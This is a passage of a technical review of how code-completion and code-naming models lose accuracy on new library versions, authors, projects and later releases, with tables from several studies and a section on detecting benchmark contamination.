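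The newest releases came out after some models' training data ended, which explains part of the decline. Among models whose training data ended partway through the releases, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points before that date and by a further 8.3 points after it. But GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show the same pattern, even though their training data end later than every release in the test.

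Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code existed for each version at the time of training. A function that PyTorch's developers added last year appears in few public projects, even if the training data include all of them. Recent functions therefore resemble the rare identifiers of an unfamiliar project. Part of the gap may also be due to rarity rather than change, since a little-used function would be hard to predict even if it had existed from the start. Comparing new functions with equally rare old ones would separate the two effects.

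### Why stating the version barely helps

In the completion task, the models first saw only the code. Adding a description of the missing function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Also adding a comment with the exact library version made almost no difference. For evolving PyTorch functions, it changed the scores of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 1.2, 1.6 and −0.1 points. With reasoning, the gains were 2.5, 2.8 and 1.7 points.

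The description helps because the code around a gap often fits several functions, an ambiguity that has little to do with time. After `torch.`, a programmer might want to sort a tensor (an array of numbers), reverse it or find its largest value, and a description makes clear which one.

A version number helps a model only if the model has learned which functions belong to which version. Models have little chance to learn this in training, because the data mix code from many versions, and projects usually list their library versions in a separate file. There are also few version mistakes to correct. When GPT-5.1 completed calls to evolving PyTorch functions with the version stated, 67.8% of its answers were correct, 15.1% were other functions that existed in that version, and 15.9% were functions that had never existed in any version. Only 0.5% were functions from the wrong version.

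Confusion between versions is more common in parameters. When GPT-5.1 had to list all the parameters of PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 12.2% of its answers belonged to another version. When it wrote actual calls, the figure was 0.8%, probably because a call needs only some of the parameters and the model uses the familiar ones.

Kuhar and colleagues obtained a similar result with older models. Stating the version raised the models' scores by 0.2 to 1.0 points on PyTorch and Matplotlib, and adding documentation for that version raised them by a further 1.6 to 13.6 points. The second gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for the documentation with a description that another language model had written after seeing the correct answer.

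Access to documentation does not guarantee that a model will use it, because a model that hasn't learned about a change has no basis for searching for it. Cipollone's team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 PyTorch completions that stated the version, and the model never used the tool.

### Which average a user experiences

The average loss of accuracy a programmer sees depends on how often their code uses functions that have changed. Someone who maintains old code with old libraries will rarely need a new function and may see almost no loss. For someone moving a project to a new library version, a benchmark of breaking changes is a better guide than an average over a whole release, because they constantly work with changed functions.

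Many programmers are closer to the first case than the release dates suggest. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 GitHub files that list a project's libraries and found that a large share of projects had fixed a library at a version well behind the latest. Programmers on these projects avoid the losses on new functions but are more exposed to errors on functions that later versions removed.

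The measured loss also depends on what is averaged. In the PyTorch completion test, about 15% of the functions were evolving. If every function counts equally, GPT-5.1's loss of 9.7 points on those functions lowers its average by 1.4 points. The loss would be smaller still in an average over all tokens, which includes brackets and keywords that library updates don't affect. In an average over all the calls programmers make, a popular function like `torch.zeros` counts thousands of times and a new one perhaps once.

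But a programmer usually wants a whole file or feature to work, and one wrong call can break it. If a share $s$ of calls involves changed functions and a file has $n$ calls, the chance that the file contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - s)^n$$

if the calls are independent. With invented values of 3% and 20 calls, the chance is 46%. Changed functions tend to occur together, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be many times the 3% that enters an average over calls. As coding tools write longer pieces of code at once, more of their output will contain a call of this kind. Some of the resulting errors are easy to miss, because an outdated function may keep working, with a warning, until a later release removes it.

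## What a new author changes

A new developer has personal habits, such as favourite names and ways of writing a loop, and usually works on a different part of the project. When Li and colleagues tested models on new authors within Elasticsearch, naming accuracy fell by a relative 1% to 49%, but their experiment cannot separate the effect of the authors' habits from that of the different subject matter. In tests that hold the subject matter constant, accuracy mostly falls less, and that of pretrained models barely falls at all. In code completion, a developer's own past code improves a model only slightly more than the same amount of code from the whole organisation.

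Suppose one programmer at the delivery company writes the route-planning code and another writes the invoicing code. A model trained on the first programmer's files will do badly on names such as `taxRate` and `creditNote`. It would do just as badly if the first programmer had written the invoicing code too, so the drop in accuracy is poor evidence about the second programmer's habits. To measure the effect of habits, a researcher needs code by both programmers on the same subject.

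### Recognising a developer in another part of the project

Bogomolov and colleagues measured how much a developer's recognisable patterns depend on the part of the project they work on. They trained models to identify who wrote a method in IntelliJ IDEA, and used the project's folders to judge how closely two pieces of code were related. They split the same methods into training and test sets in nine ways, with training sets that differed in size by less than 3%. In the strictest split, all of a developer's methods from a given top-level folder went into the same set. The loosest split divided the methods nine levels down the folder tree, so training and test methods could come from neighbouring folders.

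The better model was a version of code2vec that predicts a method's author instead of its name. Among the 21 most active developers, it identified the right one for 48% of methods under the loosest split and 22% under the strictest, a relative drop of 54%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell from 42.2% to 19.6%. Both models had reached about 98% on an older dataset of 40 developers, but each of those developers had a separate project, so a model could succeed by recognising the project.

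More than half of what the model used to recognise a developer therefore seems to come from the surrounding code. The model probably still uses some personal style, since a random guess among 21 developers would be right about 5% of the time, although always naming the most prolific developer would do better. The strictest split may also understate personal style. The team divided each developer's folders independently, so a folder that was new for one developer could be in a colleague's training data. A model that linked the folder's vocabulary to the colleague would name the wrong person.

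The team excluded developers from this test if it could not divide their methods in suitable proportions, for instance because they had worked in only one part of the project. For developers like these, splitting the data by author is nearly the same as splitting it by module.

A model can also lose accuracy on authors whose code it was trained on, because the way they write code can change over time. In a test by Bogomolov and colleagues, accuracy fell to less than a third of its starting level when the training and test code were furthest apart in time, although changes in the project may account for part of the drop.

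### Personal style in contest programs

In programming contests, thousands of people solve the same problem, so researchers can compare authors while holding the subject constant. Their solutions also contain a lot of personal style. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, fine-tuned CodeBERT to identify who wrote solutions to Google Code Jam, a former contest. For each author, they tested it only on problems that were not in that author's training data. Among 1,000 authors, it identified the right one 70.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess.

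These were the 1,000 most active authors in the collection, and the result depends heavily on how much code each supplied. In another set of 1,000 authors with only ten programs each, accuracy was 11.3%. On coursework by 690 students it was 0.2%, barely above the 0.14% expected by chance. Yemets and Horváth suggest that experienced contestants reuse personal templates, for example to read input, while students share their teachers' templates and have not yet developed their own habits.

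If a new author's style makes a model less accurate, the effect should therefore be easier to see in contest programs than in most other code. It is unclear where professional code falls between the two extremes. Style guides and automatic formatters make colleagues' code more alike, but professionals also have years to form habits of their own.

### New programmers, same problem

Hu and colleagues built CodeS from such programs. The model takes a correct solution as input and predicts which problem it solves. Its Python75 dataset has 75 problems, with 732 training programs each. Java250-S has 250 problems and Python800-S has 800, both with 180 training programs per problem.

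The team tested models on code by new programmers by picking some programmers at random for each problem and holding out their solutions. It tested them on later code by holding out the newest solutions to each problem, which was possible only for Python75 because the other datasets have no dates. In a third test, it held out solutions containing tokens that were rare or absent in other solutions to the same problem.

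The table compares CodeBERT with a convolutional network trained from scratch. It gives accuracy on familiar programs first, then on the reserved ones. Losses are in percentage points, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Reserved programs | Dataset | Convolutional network (%) | Loss | CodeBERT (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New programmers | Python75 | 96.53 → 96.47 | 0.06 (0.1%) | 98.30 → 98.53 | none (gain of 0.23) |
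| New programmers | Java250-S | 85.86 → 82.84 | 3.02 (4%) | 96.29 → 96.25 | 0.04 (0.04%) |
| New programmers | Python800-S | 77.23 → 66.94 | 10.29 (13%) | 96.19 → 96.99 | none (gain of 0.80) |
| Later submissions | Python75 | 97.51 → 92.64 | 4.87 (5%) | 98.06 → 99.44 | none (gain of 1.38) |
| Unusual tokens | Python75 | 97.50 → 61.04 | 36.46 (37%) | 98.51 → 96.92 | 1.59 (2%) |
| Unusual tokens | Java250-S | 89.01 → 65.85 | 23.16 (26%) | 96.92 → 89.27 | 7.65 (8%) |
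| Unusual tokens | Python800-S | 79.27 → 53.83 | 25.44 (32%) | 97.44 → 89.91 | 7.53 (8%) |

When the team divided programs at random, the two test scores differed by up to 1.03 points. New programmers changed CodeBERT's accuracy by less than that in every case. The changes for the other two pretrained models, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT, were also smaller, ranging from a loss of 0.49 points to a gain of 0.98.

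On Python800-S, the convolutional network lost 10.29 points on new programmers' solutions, while CodeBERT did slightly better on them than on solutions by programmers in its training data. The network's loss was therefore probably not due to the new solutions being harder in themselves, a possibility that the Elasticsearch experiment could not rule out. The network had apparently learned patterns that its training programmers shared and others did not. It lost almost nothing on Python75, perhaps because about four times as many training programs per problem covered most of the ways to write a solution.

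Accuracy fell far more on programs with unusual tokens than on programs by new authors because the team deliberately selected the most unusual token cases. A programmer picked at random mostly uses the same tokens as everyone else. The token losses therefore reflect programs with an unusual vocabulary, regardless of author, and some of those programs may be hard to classify for other reasons. Unusual structure can reduce accuracy as much. When the team held out the solutions whose syntax trees differed most from the rest, CodeBERT lost 12.48 points (13%) on Python75 and 8.78 points (9%) on Java250-S, but nothing on Python800-S.

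Two details of the programmer split could bias the measured drop in accuracy. The team reserved programmers separately for each problem, so someone reserved for one problem may have solutions to other problems in the training data, which would make the drop too small. The remaining programmers had each submitted at least two solutions, so the familiar test set may include revised versions of training programs, which would make the drop too large.

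A bigger limitation here is that CodeS tests classification, not summarisation or completion. In its classification task, the correct answer is the same whoever wrote the program, so a new programmer changes only the input. In method naming and code completion, the programmer also chooses the answer, such as `countSpaces` or `getSpaceCount`, so a new programmer probably reduces accuracy more in those tasks than in CodeS. Hu and colleagues plan to add summarisation by using each contest problem's title as the correct answer, but this would not remove the limitation, because all solutions to a problem would have the same title.

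### Training on a developer's own code

*Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025) provides the best evidence on completion. It measures how much a model improves when it learns from a developer's earlier code, rather than testing the model on an unfamiliar developer. The study covers 100 developers from the Apache Software Foundation, whose code spans 1,161 Java repositories, and 36 from Spring, whose code spans 68.

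The researchers collected lines that each developer had added to Java methods over the years. They removed the last 3 to 50 tokens of a line, or of a block of up to three lines, and the model had to restore them exactly. Each developer's 500 most recent examples formed the test set. The earlier ones, between about 1,000 and 46,600 per developer, were available for training.

The main model was a small version of T5, a transformer, with 60 million parameters. The team trained it on about 2,000 open-source projects, leaving out all Apache code for the Apache tests and all Spring code for the Spring tests. They then made two further versions for each developer, one trained on the developer's own earlier code and the other on the earlier code of all the studied developers in the organisation, up to the same date. The organisation-wide training sets held between 17,600 and 908,100 examples.

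| Result for the small T5 model | Apache, own code | Apache, organisation's code | Spring, own code | Spring, organisation's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with higher accuracy | 76 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 30 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Statistically significant gains | 33 | 70 | 8 | 17 |
| Statistically significant losses | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gain where accuracy rose (points) | 5.37 | 7.84 | 1.77 | 2.84 |
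| Average change over all developers (points, relative) | 3.8 (14%) | 7.2 (26%) | 1.4 (6%) | 2.7 (12%) |

Giagnorio and colleagues give no average over all developers, so the last row is calculated from their results for individual developers. Its values are a little lower than those in the row above because it includes developers whose accuracy did not rise. In both organisations, the organisation's code raised accuracy for more developers than their own code did, and by about twice as much on average.

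A few developers account for much of the average gain. Among the Apache developers whose own code improved the model's accuracy, the median gain was only 2 points, but two developers had gains of more than 42. In such cases, the researchers found a lot of boilerplate specific to one project. For instance, a method called `getLongnvarcharColumn` had to fetch a value by calling `readProperty`, as similar methods in the developer's earlier code did. The generic model had no information about this convention. It belongs to the project rather than the developer, since a colleague writing a similar method would also have to call `readProperty`.

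When fine-tuning on a developer's own code made the model significantly worse, the model sometimes repeated a suggestion several times or added extra tokens. The researchers suspect that smaller adjustments during fine-tuning might avoid this.

### Equal amounts of training code

The organisation's code may have helped more only because there was more of it. To check, Giagnorio and colleagues trained extra versions of the small model for the ten most active developers in each organisation. They trained one version on a random sample of the organisation's code, cut to the size of the developer's own training set, and another on unrelated open-source projects, with as many examples as the organisation's full set. The table gives average accuracy over ten developers, calculated from the individual results.

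| Further training data | Amount | Apache (%) | Spring (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7 | 21.8 |
| Unrelated projects | as much as the organisation's full set | 36.0 | 21.9 |
| Sample of the organisation's code | as much as the developer's own | 35.8 | 22.5 |
| Developer's own code | 10,100 to 46,600 examples | 38.2 | 23.4 |
| Organisation's full set | 146,300 to 888,000 examples | 41.7 | 24.8 |

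With equal amounts of data, the developer's own code worked better than the organisation's by 2.4 points at Apache and 0.9 at Spring. The difference was statistically significant for five of the 20 developers, and the organisation's sample was never significantly better. The organisation's advantage in the main experiment therefore depended on having more code.

The source of the code mattered as well as the amount. The organisation's full set beat the same amount of unrelated code by 5.7 points at Apache and 2.9 at Spring. The small sample of the organisation's code did about as well as the far larger set of unrelated code, which hardly helped at Spring.

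The names in the training data explain part of this. For the typical Apache developer, 58% of the names and constants in the test code also occurred in the organisation's training set, compared with 53% for the generic training data and 38% for the developer's own code. But the developer's own code overlapped far more with the test code for its size. It contained 11.6% of the test methods' signatures (a method's name, inputs and output type), almost the same share as the generic data, which had 1.4 million examples. The organisation's set contained 17.5%.

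### How much of the gain is personal style?

Averaged over the 20 developers, the small model reached 30.8% accuracy when trained on a developer's own code and 29.1% when trained on an equal-sized sample of the organisation's code. The difference of 1.7 points is a relative loss of 5%. Li and colleagues measured similar relative losses in completion, 6% and 7%, for two of their three Elasticsearch authors.

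Even this small difference partly reflects subject matter as well as personal habits, because a developer's earlier code comes mostly from the projects they still work on, while a random sample of Apache's code comes from many others. The gap was smaller at Spring, whose 68 repositories are presumably more alike than Apache's 1,161, which also suggests that project knowledge contributes. However, the organisation's sample included some of the developer's own code, roughly 2% to 11% of it, which would narrow the gap slightly.

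Colleagues' code can improve a model's accuracy for a developer much more than the developer's own code does. For one Apache developer, the generic model restored 26.4% of the missing code. Training on the developer's own 3,500 examples raised this to 39.2%, and training on the organisation's 720,700 examples raised it to 83.4%. The extra 44 points must have come from other people's code. For a few developers, their own code helped more. One of the most active Spring developers gained 4.4 points from their own code and 2.4 from the organisation's.

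A cleaner test of personal style would compare a developer's own code with the same amount of code that other developers wrote in the same modules. If the developer's own code helped the model more, subject matter could not explain the difference. Giagnorio and colleagues did not run this comparison, although the commit histories they used should contain the data for it.

### Larger models and real newcomers

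The gains shrink as the models get larger. The team repeated the main experiment for the same 20 developers with a T5 model of 750 million parameters and with Code Llama, a pretrained model of 7 billion parameters. The table again gives averages calculated from the individual results, with gains in points and relative gains in brackets.

| Model | No further training (%) | Gain from own code | Gain from organisation's code |
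|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60 million parameters | 26.8 | 4.0 (15%) | 6.5 (24%) |
| T5, 750 million | 31.9 | 3.2 (10%) | 5.5 (17%) |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 46.5 | 2.8 (6%) | 3.8 (8%) |

Training on the organisation's code raised the small T5 model's average accuracy to 33.2%, a gain at least as large as that from a twelvefold increase in size. Code Llama gained least, probably in part because its original training data are very likely to include Apache and Spring code. To save computing power, the researchers also trained it differently, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Its starting score comes from a version already trained on 10,000 unrelated examples, because the original model kept generating extra methods after the missing code and so rarely matched it exactly.

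Fine-tuning Code Llama on the organisation's code was only 1.0 point better than fine-tuning it on the developer's own code, compared with 2.4 points for both T5 models. As model size increased, the gain from the developer's own code fell more slowly than the gain from the organisation's code. Large models may already contain much of the shared knowledge but still lack the details of one person's work, though the evidence is limited because it comes from 20 developers and two methods of fine-tuning.

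Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that a company could use its organisation-wide model for developers who have just joined. That seems reasonable, but they did not test it directly, because every organisation-wide training set included earlier code by the developer being tested. For most of the 100 Apache developers, this code made up less than 1% of the examples, but it was the most relevant part. To measure how much accuracy falls for a newcomer, the researchers would have to retrain the model without the tested developer's code.

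## How much of the loss remains in pretrained models

Pretrained models seem to lose less accuracy on new projects and authors than the small networks in the first three-way comparison did. In that comparison, Li and colleagues measured relative losses of up to 58% in method naming. *Uncertainty Awareness of Large Language Models Under Code Distribution Shifts* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with a fine-tuned Code Llama, and the largest relative loss was 13%. Pretraining probably explains only part of the difference, because the scores, training sets and gaps in time also differed between the two studies.

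### Three grades of each shift

Li and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Code Llama and functions from the same seven Java projects as in 2021. For each kind of shift, they fine-tuned the model on one set of functions and measured its accuracy on familiar code with a development set of other functions from the same source. They then tested it on three sets, each more different from the development set than the last.

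- For time shift, they trained on releases of all seven projects from June 2020 and tested on releases from December 2020, July 2021 and January 2022. They kept to files by the same set of authors, so newcomers' code does not add an author shift.
- For project shift, they compared the tokens of every pair of projects and trained on the four that differed least from the rest: Hibernate, Presto, Spring and WildFly. The test projects were Hadoop, Gradle and Elasticsearch.
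- For author shift, they assigned each file to its main contributor and divided the files of the most active authors into four groups, one for training and three for testing.

In completion, the model had to predict a randomly chosen token from the code before it. Both tasks use F1 over sub-tokens.

Code Llama, from 2023, appears to be the newest model that researchers have tested on all three shifts in both tasks. *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* found that CodeT5, Codex and ChatGPT did worse on unfamiliar organisations, projects and modules, but it did not compare authors or dates. More recent work on shift, such as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), concerns predicting whether a program is correct.

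### Measuring the distance between two sets of code

In 2021 there was no measure of how different the authors' code was, apart from the loss itself. The newer experiment has two. The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often each token occurs. If $p(t)$ is the share of token $t$ in the shifted code and $q(t)$ its share in the development set, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_t p(t)\,\ln\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

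The divergence is zero when every token has the same share in both sets. Suppose a language has three tokens, `for`, `while` and `if`, which make up 50%, 25% and 25% of the familiar code but 25%, 50% and 25% of the shifted code. The divergence is then $0.25 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 2 + 0 = 0.17$.

The second measure is the cosine similarity between the vectors that Code Llama computes for the two sets. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A larger shift means a higher KL divergence and a lower cosine similarity.

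The table gives F1 on the development set and then on the test set, with losses in points and relative losses in brackets.

| Test code | KL | Cosine | Completion F1 | Loss | Naming F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 71.87 → 71.84 | 0.03 (0.04%) | 48.04 → 47.82 | 0.22 (0.5%) |
| Jul 2021 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 71.87 → 69.25 | 2.62 (3.6%) | 48.04 → 46.98 | 1.06 (2.2%) |
| Jan 2022 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 71.87 → 67.46 | 4.41 (6.1%) | 48.04 → 46.89 | 1.15 (2.4%) |
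| Hadoop | 1.54 | 0.87 | 68.05 → 65.76 | 2.29 (3.4%) | 53.64 → 52.86 | 0.78 (1.5%) |
| Gradle | 1.85 | 0.79 | 68.05 → 65.46 | 2.59 (3.8%) | 53.64 → 48.63 | 5.01 (9.3%) |
| Elasticsearch | 1.99 | 0.74 | 68.05 → 64.76 | 3.29 (4.8%) | 53.64 → 46.84 | 6.80 (12.7%) |
| Author group 1 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 73.69 → 72.97 | 0.72 (1.0%) | 50.94 → 49.32 | 1.62 (3.2%) |
| Author group 2 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 73.69 → 72.77 | 0.92 (1.2%) | 50.94 → 48.13 | 2.81 (5.5%) |
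| Author group 3 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 73.69 → 71.43 | 2.26 (3.1%) | 50.94 → 44.50 | 6.44 (12.6%) |

A larger KL divergence goes with a larger loss within each kind of shift, but not across kinds. In completion, the loss was larger on the January 2022 releases than on Elasticsearch, although their KL divergence was only about a sixth as large. In naming, the loss was 0.78 points on Hadoop, which has a KL divergence of 1.54, and 6.44 points on the third author group, which has a KL divergence of 0.66.

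One reason is that KL divergence depends only on token counts. When a library replaces one function with another, nearly all counts stay the same, but the right answer changes at every call to that function. A project on a new subject changes many counts, yet the model can often copy the new names from the lines before the gap.

### Does time really cost completion the most?

A loss of 4.41 points is surprisingly large for 19 months. The simple completion network of 2021 lost only 1.16 points of accuracy over more than seven years. A later release keeps many functions from earlier ones, and the test sets seem to contain whole releases, since the June 2020 code has about 487,000 functions and the January 2022 code about 548,000. If a third of the later functions were new or changed, F1 on those would have to fall by about 13 points to produce the average loss. The loss on Elasticsearch, which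 was absent from the fine-tuning data, was only 3.29 points.

Results from four variants of the model give another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues built them mainly to improve the model's confidence estimates, but each has its own F1 scores. All four average several predictions. Dropout makes each prediction with some of the network's units randomly switched off, and the ensemble uses models trained separately from different random starting points. Mutation uses copies of one model with small random changes to their parameters, and Dissector uses predictions from the network's intermediate layers. The table shows how many F1 points each variant lost between the development set and the strongest shift.

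| Version of Code Llama | Completion: time | Project | Author | Naming: time | Project | Author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.41 | 3.29 | 2.26 | 1.15 | 6.80 | 6.44 |
| Dropout | 4.14 | 4.97 | 2.75 | 1.45 | 7.29 | 5.05 |
| Ensemble | 1.96 | 4.48 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 5.66 | 4.94 |
| Mutation | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.26 | 0.96 | 6.13 | 5.41 |
| Dissector | 5.41 | 4.28 | 2.08 | 0.79 | 6.44 | 4.95 |

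In naming, all five versions lost the most accuracy on new projects and the least on later releases, as in 2021. In completion, three versions lost the most on later releases and two on new projects. The ensemble lost the least on later releases. It is the only version that combines separately trained models, so it is the best available check on whether one training run was unusual. Its result suggests that the high loss on later releases may be partly due to chance in training.

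In all five versions, a later release reduces accuracy more for code completion than for function naming. This makes sense if programmers often change the code inside a function but keep its name.

Li and colleagues also note that a new author affects completion less than it affects naming, and suggest that this is because completion depends mostly on Java's grammar, which all programmers share. The difference also appears with new projects, so the explanation probably has little to do with authors in particular.

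### What else changed between 2021 and 2024

The three shifts have different training sets, as they did in 2021. The time model was trained on about 389,000 functions, the author model on 197,000 and the project model on 173,000. Their completion scores on familiar code range from 68.05 to 73.69, and that gap is larger than any loss in the standard model's completion results. A difference of a point or two between shifts could therefore come from the training data.

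The growing loss from Hadoop to Gradle to Elasticsearch may also partly reflect names that are harder for any model to predict. Code Llama's naming scores fall in that order, and so did the scores when Allamanis and colleagues trained a separate naming model on each project's own code. Functions are also shorter in Gradle, averaging about 8 lines compared with 16 in Hadoop, so a completion model has less earlier code to work with.

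Comparisons with the 2021 losses are even less certain. The older naming experiment counted only exact matches, so a partly wrong name got no credit, whereas it gets partial credit under F1. The project model also trained on four projects instead of one, which should improve its accuracy on a fifth.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would need to train the same network twice on the same functions, starting once from random parameters and once from the pretrained ones. A network with 7 billion parameters would learn little from 173,000 functions alone, so a smaller one would be more practical. Ciniselli and colleagues included such a control in their tests of Java versions, but Li and colleagues did not.

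### Test code the model had probably already read

Code Llama had very likely been trained on the test projects before fine-tuning began. Its developers started from Llama 2, a general language model, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, *Code Llama*, 2023). About 85% of those tokens came from 859 gigabytes of publicly available code, which training covered twice on average. All seven Java projects are public, and even the newest test release appeared more than a year before Code Llama. Nobody outside Meta can check the overlap directly because, as *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (2023) points out, the developers did not disclose the specific datasets.

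The project losses therefore apply to code that was not in the fine-tuning data but was probably in the pretraining data. They are a reasonable guide for someone who fine-tunes a public model on some open-source projects and uses it on others. A company whose code has never been public should expect a larger loss, since its internal functions and names will be new to the model. The time losses have the same limitation, because all four releases were available when Code Llama's training began.

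Using only repositories created after a model's training ended reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, developed a test for whether a model has seen a repository. They look for passages that recur within the repository and end in a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess. They then give the model the start of each passage and count how often one of its attempts contains that word. If a model that had never seen the repository would succeed with probability $P_0$, the chance of at least $k$ successes in $n$ passages is

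$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} P_0^{\,i} (1-P_0)^{n-i}$$

With $P_0 = 0.1$, for example, five successes in 20 passages give $p = 0.04$, which suggests that the model has seen the code.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to 580 repositories from the completion benchmark RepoBench, all created in the last three months of 2023. For each of three models, including a larger Code Llama, between 68 and 82 repositories had a $p$ below 0.05. Up to 29 could reach that level by chance, so the number of real detections is probably lower. New repositories can also contain old code. One that the test flagged for all three models was a collection of Java teaching projects, and at least one of those projects had been on GitHub in a similar form since 2018.

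Models can score considerably higher when they have already seen the test code. Wu and colleagues excluded problems whose solutions the models had probably seen from two bug-fixing benchmarks, and the leading systems' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop was 40% for systems from 2023 and 5% for those from 2025, which the team interprets as evidence that newer models generalise better. The remaining problems may also be harder, because most are ones whose original fix developers later removed or rewrote.

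Two other experiments compared problems from before and after a model's training cut-off.

- In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o solved 52.0% of the older Java problems and 32.8% of the newer ones, a loss of 19.2 points or 37%. In Scala, it fell from 35.8% to 21.6%, a loss of 14.2 points or 40%. Its scores in Haskell and OCaml, two languages with much less public code, were low throughout and hardly changed.
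- *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports lower success after the cut-off on one set of projects for every model tested, although only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. A second set, with much less popular projects, showed no such drop.

Both patterns would be expected if the models had memorized popular code, though newer problems may also be harder. Elasticsearch, Spring and Hadoop are popular too, so pretraining may have hidden much of Code Llama's loss of accuracy on them.

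### Unusual tokens cost more than new authors or later dates

Shi and colleagues tested five smaller pretrained models on a wider range of tasks. To test changes of author and date, they reused the contest programs from CodeS, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, in which a model identifies the problem a program solves. These results are therefore not independent of the earlier ones, but they cover two more models, CodeT5 and PLBART.

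They also tested code search on CodeSearchNet. In this task, roughly the reverse of comment generation, a model ranks functions by how well they match an English description. To create unusual tokens here, they automatically replaced names and other tokens in each function while trying to preserve what the function did.

The table gives the range of changes across the five models. The first three rows are in points of accuracy, and the last two are in points of mean reciprocal rank.

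| Task and dataset | New programmers | Later programs | Unusual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising problems, Java250-S | loss of 0.39 to no change | – | loss of 6.31 to 10.99 |
| Recognising problems, Python75 | gain of 0.42 to 0.54 | gain of 1.08 to 1.59 | loss of 1.68 to 4.64 |
| Recognising problems, Python800-S | loss of 0.37 to gain of 1.15 | – | loss of 8.15 to 9.91 |
| Code search, Java | – | – | loss of 11.94 to 19.55 |
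| Code search, Python | – | – | loss of 30.41 to 41.35 |

Testing on code from new programmers or later dates made little difference to accuracy, which often rose slightly. Some of these gains depend on the choice of score. On Python800-S, three models gained about one point of accuracy on new programmers' code but lost 0.64 to 0.95 points of macro-F1, which gives every contest problem equal weight.

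Unusual tokens always lowered the score. In Python code search, the relative loss was 47% for CodeT5 and 69% for RoBERTa. Rewriting the structure of the same functions lowered the score by at most 1.18 points, so the models apparently match descriptions to code mainly through its names. A summarisation model also has to connect names with English words, so it would probably have similar trouble with an unfamiliar vocabulary. This reliance on names may explain why a new author has almost no effect in contest programs but lowers Code Llama's naming score by up to 12.6%, since colleagues working on different parts of a project use different words. Automatic rewriting probably changes names more than switching to a different colleague's code does, so the code search losses are likely to be higher than those in ordinary use.

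The team tested API updates on 134 programming tasks from CodeUpdateArena, a benchmark of changes to Python functions, which is too few for firm conclusions. After the updates, CodeT5 solved about eight fewer tasks (a fall of 5.94 percentage points) and PLBART about three more (a rise of 2.40 points). Unless the starting scores were very low, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The comparison of stable and evolving functions in *LibEvoBench* is much better evidence about library changes.

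### Alignment between familiar and shifted code

Shi and colleagues also examined the vectors that each layer of a network computes for a program. Their alignment score measures how similar these vectors remain after a shift. At layer $l$, it is

$$\text{Align}_l = \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \cos\left(\mu_{u,l}^{\text{familiar}},\ \mu_{u,l}^{\text{shifted}}\right)$$

where $U$ is a set of matched items. For rewritten code, an item is one program, and the two vectors represent the original and the rewrite. For new programmers and later dates, no such pairs exist, so an item is a whole contest problem, and each vector is the average over its solutions. A score of 1 means that the shift did not change the vectors' direction at all.

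The average alignment was 0.940 (an angle of roughly 20 degrees) in settings where every score for the task fell, and 0.982 (roughly 11 degrees) in the others. Shi and colleagues conclude that weaker alignment goes with a loss of performance, but alignment would be a poor predictor of a loss in a particular case. RoBERTa averaged 0.984 even in settings where its performance fell, which is higher than the average for settings without a general decline. PLBART averaged 0.829 in settings where its performance fell, so alignment differed more between these two models than between the two groups of settings.

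The matching method may also exaggerate that difference. Averaging many solutions smooths out their individual quirks, so two averages tend to be more alike than two single programs. The team used averages for new programmers and later dates, the shifts that rarely reduced performance.

Another measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the vectors use. When it falls, the vectors of different programs are more similar, which makes it harder to pick out the right program. In settings where performance declined, effective rank was lower for shifted code in 71% of layer measurements, compared with 51% in the other settings. For code search alone, the figure in settings with a decline was 95%.

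Fine-tuning itself may increase the distance between familiar and shifted code. When CodeBERT was fine-tuned for Python code search, the alignment between original and rewritten functions in its last layer fell from about 0.975 to about 0.917. In the same comparison for contest programs from later dates, where accuracy had not fallen, the measurements for older and newer programs were nearly the same both before and after fine-tuning.

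## Whether a model's confidence warns of the shift

A code model's confidence is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right, but a poor one to whether the input comes from a later release, a new project or a new author. For example, if the delivery company's model correctly completes a closing bracket in an unfamiliar project, it should be confident even though the input is shifted. The same model may well be wrong when it guesses a rare name, even in a project it trained on. Researchers therefore test error detection, which means picking out wrong answers, separately from shift detection, which means picking out inputs that differ from the training data.

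Studies usually score both error detection and shift detection with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). In error detection, this is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. In shift detection, it is the probability that a random shifted input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

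### Six measures of uncertainty

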